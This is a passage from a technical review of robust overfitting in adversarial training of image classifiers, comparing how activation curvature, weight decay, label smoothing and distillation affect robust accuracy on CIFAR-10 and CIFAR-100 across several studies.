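The CIFAR-10 comparison is also a weak test, because the ReLU network hardly overfitted. Its robust accuracy dropped by 1.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 and 6.3 for Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18, both measured under 20-step PGD. Most of the difference comes from robust accuracy at the end of training, which was 44.44% and 46.20% for those two networks. SiLU's final 48.91% would have been a clear improvement on either, though accuracies from different studies aren't strictly comparable.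 On CIFAR-100, ReLU's drop of 7.1 points is close to the 6.7 that Rice and colleagues measured.

Singla and colleagues also plotted the loss under attack on CIFAR-10. With ReLU, test loss started to rise soon after the first learning rate cut. With SiLU, it kept falling and ended below the loss of ReLU's best checkpoint, even though the ReLU checkpoint classified more test images correctly. This could happen if SiLU's wrong predictions were less confident. A wrong prediction that gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, while one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.6. The falling loss therefore doesn't show that SiLU made the network more accurate under attack.

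### The case for changing the activation

Early stopping needs held-out images, repeated attacks on them during training and a choice of checkpoint. Other remedies add settings to tune or make training slower. Singla and colleagues argue that a low-curvature activation avoids these drawbacks because it changes one function and lets training run to the end, by which time clean accuracy has usually improved.

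The table compares the available choices. It gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, robust | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, early stopping | 51.06 | 81.62 | 25.91 | 51.05 |
| ReLU, end of training | 49.25 | 83.73 | 18.81 | 51.58 |
| SiLU, early stopping | 49.41 | 80.57 | 25.82 | 52.18 |
| SiLU, end of training | 48.91 | 80.55 | 24.29 | 52.65 |

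The argument holds up well on CIFAR-100. At the end of training, SiLU has higher robust and clean accuracy than ReLU. Compared with an early-stopped ReLU network, the fully trained SiLU network has 1.6 points less robust accuracy and 1.6 points more clean accuracy, and it doesn't require choosing a stopping point. When both are stopped early, SiLU matches ReLU's robust accuracy and has 1.1 points more clean accuracy.

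On CIFAR-10, an early-stopped ReLU network does better than either SiLU network on both measures. Practitioners also have to choose the activation, and no single choice suits both datasets in these results. If they need held-out images to make that choice, they could use the same images for early stopping.

### Varying the curvature of one activation

LiSHT and SiLU differ in more than curvature. For example, LiSHT is symmetric, so large negative inputs produce large positive outputs. To vary curvature with fewer other differences, Singla and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with parametric SiLU at five values of β. They did the same with LeakyReLU, varying k, its slope for negative inputs.

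All the figures in the table are from the final checkpoint, with accuracy in per cent.

| Activation | Curvature or jump in slope | Robust, training | Robust, test | Gap | Clean, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric SiLU, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00 | 45.24 | 1.8 | 73.57 |
| Parametric SiLU, β = 1 | 0.5 | 56.15 | 48.91 | 7.2 | 80.55 |
| Parametric SiLU, β = 2 | 1 | 69.65 | 49.60 | 20.1 | 83.39 |
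| Parametric SiLU, β = 4 | 2 | 83.00 | 49.92 | 33.1 | 84.48 |
| Parametric SiLU, β = 10 | 5 | 89.20 | 50.63 | 38.6 | 83.57 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.74 | 48.71 | 4.0 | 79.56 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.3 | 0.7 | 63.06 | 49.62 | 13.4 | 83.56 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.2 | 0.8 | 69.64 | 49.34 | 20.3 | 84.21 |
| ReLU (k = 0) | 1 | 82.46 | 49.47 | 33.0 | 83.73 |
| LeakyReLU, k = −0.2 | 1.2 | 85.89 | 48.16 | 37.7 | 83.01 |

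The LeakyReLU results show that an activation doesn't need to be smooth to narrow the gap. Every LeakyReLU in the table has a kink, but the gap shrinks steadily as the two slopes become more alike. Singla and colleagues give only final accuracies for this sweep, so we can't tell whether the drop in robustness late in training also shrank.

Parametric SiLU networks with lower curvature were less robust, contrary to expectation. As β rose from 0.5 to 10, the gap widened from 1.8 points to 38.6, but final robust accuracy also rose, from 45.24% to 50.63%. Yu and colleagues likewise argue that an activation curvature of 1 or less is too low for the best robustness.

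A small drop doesn't require low curvature either. With early stopping, the network with β = 10 beat the ReLU network by 1.24 points in clean accuracy and 0.33 points in robust accuracy. Its best robust accuracy was therefore about 51.4%, and its drop was about 0.8 points, less than half of ReLU's, even though its activation has ten times the curvature of SiLU and its gap was wider than ReLU's.

### Is this more than underfitting?

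The activation function approaches a straight line at one end of each sweep, as β falls towards 0 or k rises towards 1. With the same number of weights, a network with nearly straight activations is less flexible, so it fits its training images less closely. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that training error is higher with low-curvature activations. A sceptic could say that the gap narrowed only because the networks underfitted.

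The CIFAR-10 figures support much of this objection. Across the 13 activation settings, robust training accuracy ranged from 47% to 92%, but final robust test accuracy stayed between 45% and 51%. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore mostly reflects how well each network fitted its training images.

A few of these networks have almost the same training accuracy, so comparing them is fairer. Parametric SiLU with β = 2 and LeakyReLU with k = 0.2 reached 69.65% and 69.64% on the training images, and their test accuracies differed by 0.3 points. Parametric SiLU with β = 4 fitted the training images about as well as ReLU and was about half a point more robust on the test images. When training accuracy is equal, the choice between these activations makes little difference to the gap between training and test accuracy.

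Every form of regularisation tends to lower training accuracy, so the drop is a problem only if the network does no better on new images. On CIFAR-10, SiLU mainly underfits. Its robust accuracy is lower than ReLU's at the best checkpoint and no higher at the end of training, and its final clean accuracy is 3.2 points lower.

SiLU is a useful regulariser on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on clean training images fell from 98.58% to 68.73%, but accuracy on clean test images rose by about a point, and final robust test accuracy rose by 5.5 points. CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, which probably makes ReLU networks more prone to overfitting.

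Even there, another form of regularisation might work as well. Rice and colleagues closed the gap with strong weight penalties, but this reduced robustness. Early stopping also limits how closely a network fits its training images, and on CIFAR-100 an early-stopped ReLU network had slightly higher robust accuracy than a SiLU network at the end of training. Researchers could isolate the activation's effect by increasing weight decay until a ReLU network's training accuracy matched SiLU's final 38%, then comparing the two networks on test images.

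An independent experiment by Stutz and colleagues suggests that underfitting isn't the whole explanation. SiLU fitted the perturbed training images better than ReLU did, yet it reduced the drop from 8.2 points to 6.3 and raised robust accuracy at both checkpoints. However, the gap grew by 2.3 points.

This result contradicts the large reduction in the gap that Singla and colleagues found, but supports a modest reduction in robust overfitting. The training settings may explain the difference. Singla and colleagues don't mention exempting batch normalisation from weight decay, which *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found crucial for smooth activations. If they left it out, the settings could have caused some of the underfitting, and a different recipe might avoid it.

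### Wider networks and double descent

Singla and colleagues also trained Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with ReLU and SiLU. With ReLU, robust test error at the end of training followed the double descent curve that Rice and colleagues reported, but with SiLU it kept falling as the networks became wider. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 did as well as a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, which had about 14 times as many weights because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width.

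The abstract of "Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training" presents the absence of double descent as a separate benefit of low curvature, but it may be another result of the same regularising effect. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that well-tuned regularisation can remove double descent in ordinary training. Early stopping seems to have a similar effect, because the best checkpoints that Rice and colleagues saved kept improving as the networks became wider.

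SiLU's advantage disappeared in very wide networks, where the final ReLU networks had about the same test error as the best SiLU networks. Singla and colleagues concede that low-curvature activations may not be useful at these widths. This limits the result's practical value, since wide networks are also the most robust. This pattern would make sense if SiLU mainly helps networks of moderate width, where double descent makes ReLU perform worst.

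*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) concludes that smooth activations help more when the network is too small for adversarial training. At the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, replacing ReLU with softplus raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 53.58% to 54.30%. In a Wide ResNet, accuracy under the same attack fell from 56.60% to 56.44%, although accuracy under AutoAttack rose by half a point.

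### Weight decay and random variation

Singla and colleagues used the same weight decay, 5 × 10⁻⁴, for every activation. The comparison is not necessarily fair, because each activation may need a different value. In Pang and colleagues' Wide ResNet with ReLU, raising weight decay from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. That 5.8-point gain is larger than any difference between activations in the CIFAR-10 results above.

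Pang and colleagues also had to reduce weight decay to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for several other activations, including ELU and CELU, because the usual value made them much worse. Even then, CELU was 2.2 points less robust than ReLU under ten-step PGD. But *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reports that CELU beat ReLU in clean and robust accuracy when PGD used many steps. Such reversals are a reason to distrust any ranking of activations based on a single training recipe.

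*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* controls for weight decay most carefully. The researchers chose the best of three weight decay values for each activation, then compared ReLU with SiLU, softplus and GELU in networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They repeated each experiment with different random seeds. After 100 epochs of TRADES training, ReLU was more robust than the smooth activations in most cases.

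They then trained CIFAR-10 networks for 400 epochs with weight averaging, and SiLU became clearly better than ReLU. One possible reason is that the longer recipe leaves more time for robust overfitting. It spends about 133 epochs at a reduced learning rate, compared with 25 in the shorter recipe, so an activation that limits overfitting would help more. But the recipes also differ in batch size, attack step size and the use of weight averaging, so the cause is uncertain.

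Many of the differences are small, so random variation between training runs matters. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports a robust accuracy of 50.80%, plus or minus 0.23 points, across ten training runs of the same Wide ResNet. If the 0.23 is a standard deviation, two identical runs would typically differ by about 0.3 points. Singla and colleagues give two different robust accuracies for their final ReLU network on CIFAR-10, 49.25% and 49.47%, alongside identical training and clean accuracies.

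By this rough standard, the final accuracies of ReLU, GELU, Mish and SiLU on CIFAR-10 are practically the same. ReLU's lead over SiLU at the best checkpoint is too large to dismiss as noise, and so is SiLU's 5.5-point lead at the end of training on CIFAR-100. The reduction in the CIFAR-10 drop, from 1.8 points to 0.5, is less certain because each drop is the difference between two noisy measurements. In the main experiment by Rice and colleagues, robust error had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over the last five epochs alone.

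### AutoAttack and extra training data

Singla and colleagues tested only with PGD, which can miss adversarial examples. If it misses more with one activation or checkpoint than with another, both the ranking of activations and the drop in robust accuracy could change.

*Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* compares activations under AutoAttack but reports only the best checkpoint from a single run, so it can't show whether SiLU reduces the late drop. It does include a useful test of the underfitting objection, because the researchers trained some networks with six million extra images from a generative model. With that much data, overfitting should be less of a problem, and a network that can't fit its data closely should be at a disadvantage.

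The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent. The last column is for parametric SiLU, with β starting at 1 and learned during training. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network.

| Network | Training data | ReLU | SiLU | Parametric SiLU, learned β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 44.58 | 46.78 | 45.45 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 42.5 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 45.98 | 47.51 | 47.03 |
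| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.2 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 with extra images | 53.67 | 54.07 | 55.20 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 with extra images | 51.3 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 with extra images | 59.27 | 55.10 | 60.37 |

On CIFAR-10 alone, SiLU was 1.5 to 2.2 points more robust than ReLU in all three networks. Singla and colleagues found the opposite order at the best checkpoint of a ResNet-18. The studies may disagree because they tested with different attacks or because this one lowered the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve. On CIFAR-100, SiLU was slightly less robust than ReLU, and its clean accuracy was 5.3 points lower.

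With the extra images, SiLU's advantage almost vanished in the ResNet-18 and became a deficit of 4.2 points in the Wide ResNet. The deficit came from fixing β at 1, since the Wide ResNet with parametric SiLU, which learns β, was 5.3 points more robust than the one with plain SiLU. Across the networks in the study, training increased β, which made parametric SiLU more like ReLU and raised its curvature.

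Without extra images, however, plain SiLU beat the learned version in all three CIFAR-10 networks. The learned activations could reach higher training accuracy but generalised less well. A fixed, gently curved activation therefore seems to act as a regulariser, which helps when training images are scarce but limits the network when they are plentiful.

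## Is there a best amount of activation curvature for robustness?

Since training tends to make parametric SiLU bend more sharply than plain SiLU, the best curvature may lie between SiLU's and ReLU's. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu and colleagues put the best maximum second derivative between 4 and 10, which is 8 to 20 times SiLU's. Other experiments also favour a sharp but smooth bend over ReLU's kink, though the size of the benefit varies between them. The best value probably depends on the training settings.

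### A family of activations with adjustable curvature

Yu and colleagues used three related functions to vary curvature without relying on a single shape. The first is parametric softplus, log(1 + e^(αx))/α. Multiplying its slope by x gives the second, x·sigmoid(αx), which is parametric SiLU with α in place of β. Multiplying the slope of the second by x gives the third. Each step doubles the second derivative at zero, because the second derivative of x·h'(x) at zero is 2h''(0), where h is the previous function.

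In the table, s stands for sigmoid(αx).

| Function | Formula | Activation curvature | α for a curvature of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric softplus | log(1 + e^(αx))/α | α/4 | 28 |
| Parametric SiLU | x·s | α/2 | 14 |
| Third function | x·s + αx²·s·(1 − s) | α | 7 |

All three approach ReLU as α grows. For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each function at every whole-number α from 1 to 50. They used DAJAT, a variant of adversarial training based on data augmentation, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested each network with AutoAttack.

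At the same α, the three functions gave clearly different robust accuracies, but when robust accuracy was plotted against activation curvature, their curves nearly coincided up to a curvature of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until the curvature reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined, most steeply for the third function.

The three activation functions give similar results, which is good evidence that the sharpness of the bend matters more than its exact shape. However, the slope of each function changes by 1 in total, so a higher peak in the second derivative always comes with a narrower bend, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

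The evidence for a decline at high curvature is also weaker than it appears. Yu and colleagues describe the sweep as covering curvatures from 1 to 50, but only the third function reaches 50. Because α is at most 50, parametric softplus reaches only 12.5 and parametric SiLU only 25.

Yu and colleagues repeated the sweep with parametric SiLU in other settings. Robustness still peaked at a curvature between 4 and 10 for a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES, for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES or with DKL (which uses a modified Kullback–Leibler divergence as its loss), and on CIFAR-100.

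In a unit with batch normalisation, the best activations in the sweep behave almost exactly like ReLU for most inputs. Suppose the inputs to the activation have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a roughly normal distribution. Parametric SiLU bends roughly where sigmoid(αx) rises from 0.1 to 0.9, which is between x = −2.2/α and x = 2.2/α. About 97% of inputs fall in this interval with plain SiLU, compared with about 22% at a curvature of 4 and 9% at a curvature of 10.

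### How much does the best curvature help?

Yu and colleagues compared the three functions, each with a curvature of 7, with standard activations in a ResNet-18 trained with DAJAT on CIFAR-10. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Activation | Activation curvature | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63 | 48.75 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
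| ELU | 1 | 78.39 | 43.11 |
| Parametric softplus | 7 | 86.65 | 54.57 |
| Parametric SiLU | 7 | 87.24 | 54.79 |
| Third function | 7 | 86.08 | 54.49 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.01 | infinite | 84.52 | 51.24 |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23 | 51.37 |

The most informative comparison is between SiLU and parametric SiLU, which use the same formula with α = 1 and α = 14, respectively. Parametric SiLU, which has the sharper bend, had 6.7 points more robust accuracy and 4.7 points more clean accuracy. ReLU, the limit of an infinitely sharp bend, was 3.4 points less robust than parametric SiLU. In this experiment, too gentle a bend therefore reduced robust accuracy about twice as much as a kink did.

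SiLU's lower clean accuracy suggests that it underfitted, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Singla and colleagues. Yu and colleagues also found that clean accuracy fell at curvatures below 4 when they trained networks without attacks.

Yu and colleagues trained each network in the sweep only once, so some of the differences are noise. Repeated runs in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* appear to have a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. If the same is true here, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good networks would beat the average by about half a point through chance alone. That is far less than the 3.4-point lead over ReLU, and three different functions with a curvature of 7 scored within 0.3 points of one another. Noise could still affect where the range appears to begin and end, so the sweep is weak evidence that a curvature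 of 5 is better than 3.

Yu and colleagues don't state whether their accuracies come from the best or the final checkpoint. If they come from the final one, part of the lead over ReLU could be due to losing less robustness late in training. That would not explain the lead over SiLU, which usually loses little robustness. Without learning curves or training accuracies, the experiment provides no direct evidence about robust overfitting.

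ELU is the clearest evidence that curvature alone doesn't determine robustness. Its activation curvature is slightly higher than GELU's, but its robust accuracy was 8.6 points lower. The two functions also differ for large negative inputs, where ELU levels off at −1 and GELU returns to zero.

Negative outputs can't explain the whole pattern. Raising α from 1 to 14 makes parametric SiLU's dip below zero shallower, from −0.28 to −0.02, which might have improved robustness by itself. But parametric softplus never goes below zero, and at a curvature of 7 it was almost exactly as robust as parametric SiLU.

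Yu and colleagues explain the best range by a flatter loss, but they haven't tested this explanation on adversarially trained networks.

The sharper functions need not take much more time or memory to run. In ordinary training, the third function used about three times as much memory as ReLU and took 51% longer, with no benefit in robustness. Parametric SiLU took 18% longer than ReLU, while plain SiLU took no longer. Since parametric SiLU equals SiLU(αx)/α, computing it with the software's existing SiLU function would probably avoid most of the extra time.

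### An earlier result with a different explanation

Yu and colleagues had already found a similar optimum in their 2025 paper *RCR-AF*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with weight averaging, using parametric softplus with a limit on its input. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest, at 51.96%, when α was 36 (a curvature of 9). ReLU reached 49.82%, GELU 49.36% and SiLU 47.45%. The comparison slightly favours these standard activations, because their figures are the best of three runs and each setting of the new function was run only once.

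The 2025 explanation used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and didn't involve curvature. The input limit was about ±66.7/α, so raising α from 5 to 36 tightened it from ±13.3 to ±1.85. Tighter limits reduce the bound on complexity, which Yu and colleagues expected to improve generalisation.

In that experiment, α changed both the curvature and the input limit, so either could have produced the optimum. The formulas in the 2026 paper have no input limit, yet the best range was about the same, so curvature is the more likely cause. The complexity bound keeps shrinking as α grows, so it doesn't by itself predict that accuracy will peak and then fall.

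### Letting training choose the shape

*Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* provides a more independent test, because a different group ran it and let training adjust the curvature. The researchers first tested the direct effect of the activation function's shape on networks trained without attacks. These networks have almost no resistance to strong attacks, so the researchers used two weak attacks, four-step PGD and a random search limited to 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose and then fell as α increased for both parametric SiLU and parametric softplus, though the trend was clearer for parametric SiLU. There was no clear trend on ImageNette.

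They then made α trainable during adversarial training, with one value shared by the whole network. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and six million generated images. The last column is the difference in percentage points.

| Activation | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | Gain from the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 49.41 | 49.14 | −0.3 |
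| SiLU | 54.07 | 55.10 | 1.0 |
| ReLU | 53.67 | 59.27 | 5.6 |
| Parametric SiLU, learned α | 55.20 | 60.37 | 5.2 |
| Parametric softplus, learned α | 56.78 | 60.94 | 4.2 |
| PSSiLU, learned α and b | 58.21 | 61.96 | 3.8 |

Networks with the two lowest-curvature activations gained almost nothing from the larger architecture. Since plain and parametric SiLU networks can compute the same functions, the gap between them in the Wide ResNet must come from training. The plain network could have increased its curvature by learning larger weights, but apparently it didn't increase it enough.

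PSSiLU, which the researchers designed, is x·(sigmoid(αx) − b)/(1 − b). The parameter b allows positive outputs for negative inputs, which had helped against the weak attacks. During adversarial training with a penalty on b, b shrank to about zero, and at zero PSSiLU is the same as parametric SiLU. Even so, PSSiLU was 1.6 points more robust than parametric SiLU in the Wide ResNet and 3.0 points in the ResNet-18.

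The researchers suggest that the extra parameter helped training reach a better solution. That may be right, but they used only one random seed. Without the generated images, PSSiLU was 0.8 points less robust than parametric SiLU in the ResNet-18. Networks that end up with nearly the same activation formula can evidently differ in robustness as much as networks with quite different formulas.

The consistency of parametric SiLU's advantage over ReLU is more persuasive than any single figure. The study compared the two in 14 combinations of network, training data, training method and type of budget, and parametric SiLU was more robust in all of them, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Plain SiLU was more robust than ReLU in only seven, ranging from 4.2 points worse to 3.6 points better.

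These results support the idea that a sharp but smooth bend is a safer choice than SiLU or ReLU. They don't confirm the range from 4 to 10, because the researchers plot the learned shapes without giving the values of α. The learned value also isn't necessarily the best for robustness, because training adjusts α to reduce the training loss. A rise in α therefore shows that sharper bends fit the training images better, but they may not make the model more robust on new images.

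### Standard activations rank differently in different studies

If curvature were the main influence on robustness, standard activations should rank in roughly the same order everywhere. The table shows their robust accuracy minus ReLU's, in percentage points, after training on CIFAR-10 without extra images.

| Study | Network | Test | GELU | SiLU | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | +0.3 | −3.3 | −8.3 |
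| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | −0.5 | −2.4 | – |
| *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | – | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* | Wide ResNet | AutoAttack | – | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 10-step PGD | −1.4 | – | −1.5 |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* | Wide ResNet | Similar to AutoAttack | −0.1 | +0.6 | −1.6 |

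ELU ranges from 2.2 points better than ReLU to 8.3 points worse on the same network, a ResNet-18. SiLU ranges from 2.2 points better to 3.3 points worse. These differences are too large to be random variation between runs, so the training settings must matter a great deal.

The results from Pang and colleagues fit a preference for higher curvature fairly well. Softplus was the only smooth activation in their comparison to beat ReLU. Its curvature was presumably 2.5, since they took their activation settings from Xie and colleagues, who used softplus with α = 10. Pang and colleagues instead noticed that functions with negative outputs tended to do worse on CIFAR-10.

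Their finding that softplus helps smaller networks more also held with TRADES. Softplus raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.96% to 50.35% in a ResNet-18, but only from 53.80% to 53.88% in a Wide ResNet, and it lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.39% to 54.21%, in a Wide ResNet twice as wide. But network size can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues found the same best range of curvature in a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, and the learned activations beat ReLU in both.

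*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* provides the strongest evidence against the claim that SiLU's curvature is too low. The researchers chose checkpoints using held-out images and tested them with attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. SiLU had the highest robust accuracy of six activations, at 51.40%, compared with 50.80% for ReLU. (The paper's text gives the gain as 0.8 points, but the figures in its table differ by 0.6.) With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, SiLU's lead grew to 1.1 points, with 59.54% against ReLU's 58.41%.

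The comparison is slightly biased towards SiLU, because its result comes from the better of two runs, as judged on the held-out images, while ReLU's is the average of ten. This bias would typically add no more than about 0.1 points, so the gain with extra images is probably real. The researchers still concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice", because the ranking of the other activations changed when they added images.

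The two studies disagree even when the amount of extra data is the same. In the study of learned activations, the same type of Wide ResNet, trained with the same 500,000 extra images, was 0.7 points less robust with SiLU than with ReLU. The studies used different learning rate schedules, batch sizes and rules for choosing a checkpoint, and any of these could have reversed the ranking of SiLU and ReLU.

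*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* concludes that ReLU is usually the best of eleven activations, but its evidence is weak. The researchers compared the activations using only a one-step attack. They also added random noise to the test images, which can disrupt a perturbation computed without that noise. A real attacker could account for the noise.

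The rankings in that study also change abruptly with the training settings. With a constant learning rate, robust accuracy was 67.96% with ReLU and 49.72% with softplus. With a decaying learning rate, it was 50.67% with ReLU and 58.86% with softplus. With RReLU, which gives negative inputs a random slope, increasing the training attack from 14 steps to 21 lowered robust accuracy from 55.67% to 39.28%. Swings this large make it hard to attribute any of the differences to the activation.

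### Weight decay could move the best value

Weight decay is one of the most likely reasons for the disagreements. Pang and colleagues measured a 1.5-point deficit for ELU in a network with reduced weight decay, and ELU did much worse at the usual value. Yu and colleagues don't report their weight decay. If they used the same value for every activation, it could account for some of the 8.3-point deficit they found for ELU.

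Weight decay can also change how sharply an activation bends in practice. Batch normalisation multiplies each unit's normalised sum, z, by a learned scale, c. If parametric SiLU comes next, the result is

σ_α(cz) = c·σ_(cα)(z)

The unit therefore behaves like one with parameter cα instead of α. If weight decay shrinks c from 1 to 0.5, an activation with curvature 7 acts like one with curvature 3.5, which is outside the best range.

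The best value of α should depend on whether the training program applies weight decay to these scales and how strongly the decay shrinks them. This could explain why, after 400 epochs with weight averaging, SiLU beat ReLU in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* but was 2.4 points worse in *RCR-AF*. *RCR-AF* doesn't describe how the batch normalisation layers were treated.

Even the importance of weight decay varies between studies. Pang and colleagues gained 5.8 points of robust accuracy by increasing it from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, the same increase raised the robust accuracy of a slightly shallower ReLU network only from 50.72% to 50.80%, although removing weight decay completely lowered it to 45.74%.

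Pang and colleagues observed that networks with less weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier. They suspected that this early overfitting made the networks less robust, so they cut the learning rate sooner, before the overfitting began. The networks with less weight decay were still less robust.

Varying α and weight decay together would show how general the best range of α is. If robustness depends on the curvature of the activation function itself, it should peak at an α between 4 and 10 at every weight decay. If it depends instead on how sharp the bend is relative to the unit's inputs, the peak should move to a higher α whenever weight decay shrinks the scale of those inputs.

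### The most robust activation can have the widest gap

The results are most consistent for the comparison between ReLU and a smooth function that bends more sharply than SiLU. In the sweep by Singla and colleagues, parametric SiLU with β = 10 had the highest final robust test accuracy. Its curvature is 5, which is within the range that Yu and colleagues recommend. The sweep didn't include β values above 10, so it can't show whether accuracy would fall at higher curvatures.

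The size of the advantage is much less certain. At the best checkpoint, the β = 10 network from Singla and colleagues beat ReLU by only about 0.3 points under PGD. Learned parametric SiLU led by 0.6 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack, and Yu and colleagues report leads of 2.1 and 3.4 points in their two papers. The largest gains come from Yu and colleagues, who proposed the functions themselves and tried dozens of settings for them in both papers.

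The advantage of a sharper bend may also be limited to small images and multi-step training attacks. On ImageNet, where Xie and colleagues trained with a one-step attack, SiLU was 3.6 points more robust than parametric softplus with a curvature of 2.5. A one-step attack relies more on the gradient changing slowly, which could favour gentler bends. Repeating the curvature sweep on ImageNet with one-step and multi-step attacks would test this.

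The best curvature depends on whether the goal is the most robust network or the smallest robust generalisation gap. In the parametric SiLU sweep by Singla and colleagues, the most robust network had the widest gap and the least robust one had the narrowest. The best curvature for limiting the late fall in robustness is still unknown, because none of the larger sweeps includes results for both the best and the final checkpoint.

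## Which other remedies work, and how do they compare?

Using a gently curved activation such as SiLU takes almost no extra compute and often reduces the drop in robust accuracy late in training, but it doesn't reliably raise the peak. Softening the training labels, averaging the weights, altering the training images more heavily or adding new images can do both. Early stopping already avoids most of the drop, so robust accuracy at the best checkpoint is a clearer measure of what each remedy adds.

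### Softer labels

Label smoothing takes some of the probability that a one-hot label gives the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Pang and colleagues tried four amounts, from 0.1 to 0.4, on CIFAR-10. The best amount raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 49.24% in a ResNet-18 and from 52.19% to 53.00% in a Wide ResNet, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

These figures come from the best checkpoint, and training ended ten epochs after the first learning rate cut, so they can't show whether smoothing prevents a later drop. In tests by Stutz and colleagues, label smoothing lowered robust error at the end of training by only 1.6 points.

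Label smoothing gives every image of a class the same label. Distillation gives each image its own label, based on the predictions of another network, the teacher. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined distillation with weight averaging. They used two teachers, one trained on clean images and one trained adversarially. Wei and colleagues write the loss for a single teacher as

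(1 − λ) · L( f(x + δ), y ) + λ · KL( f(x + δ)/T, g(x + δ)/T )

Here f gives the scores of the network being trained and g gives the teacher's scores. L is the usual loss on the one-hot label y, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions, and λ sets the teacher's weight. The temperature T divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. With three classes and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at T = 1, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 2. Averaging the T = 2 probabilities with a one-hot label for the first class gives 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07.

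Dong, Liu and Shang, whose blended labels had almost removed the drop on CIFAR-10, also re-ran Chen and colleagues' method. The fixed settings in the table are T = 2 and λ = 0.5. The tuned settings are the values of T and λ that gave the lowest loss on perturbed held-out images. All the networks are ResNet-18s, and the figures are percentage accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, end | SVHN, best | SVHN, end |
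|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.35 | 41.42 | 47.83 | 39.77 |
| Robust teacher, fixed settings | 48.76 | 46.33 | – | – |
| Robust teacher, tuned settings | 49.05 | 48.80 | – | – |
| Two teachers and weight averaging, fixed settings | 49.98 | 49.89 | 47.88 | 46.46 |
| Two teachers and weight averaging, tuned settings | 50.03 | 50.05 | 50.58 | 50.09 |

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' method eliminated the drop in robust accuracy and raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 2.6 points. It also avoided the loss of clean accuracy that comes with early stopping, ending training at 85.52%, compared with 82.67% for an early-stopped network. On SVHN, the fixed settings reduced the drop from 8.1 points to 1.4 but left the best checkpoint's robust accuracy unchanged, while tuning the settings raised it by 2.7 points.

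The tuned settings for CIFAR-10 were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8, so the one-hot label had a weight of 0.2. Tuning also made the method less sensitive to how the model weights were averaged. With a different averaging rule, the drop returned to about one point under the fixed settings but stayed at 0.1 points under the tuned ones.

A robust teacher with tuned settings raised accuracy under Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, from 53.47% to 55.23% at the best checkpoint and from 48.90% to 55.17% at the end of training. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so these gains don't come from softer labels making the network less confident, which could fool a gradient-based attack. With TRADES, the same method raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only a quarter of a point at the best checkpoint, but it still removed most of the drop in accuracy after that checkpoint.

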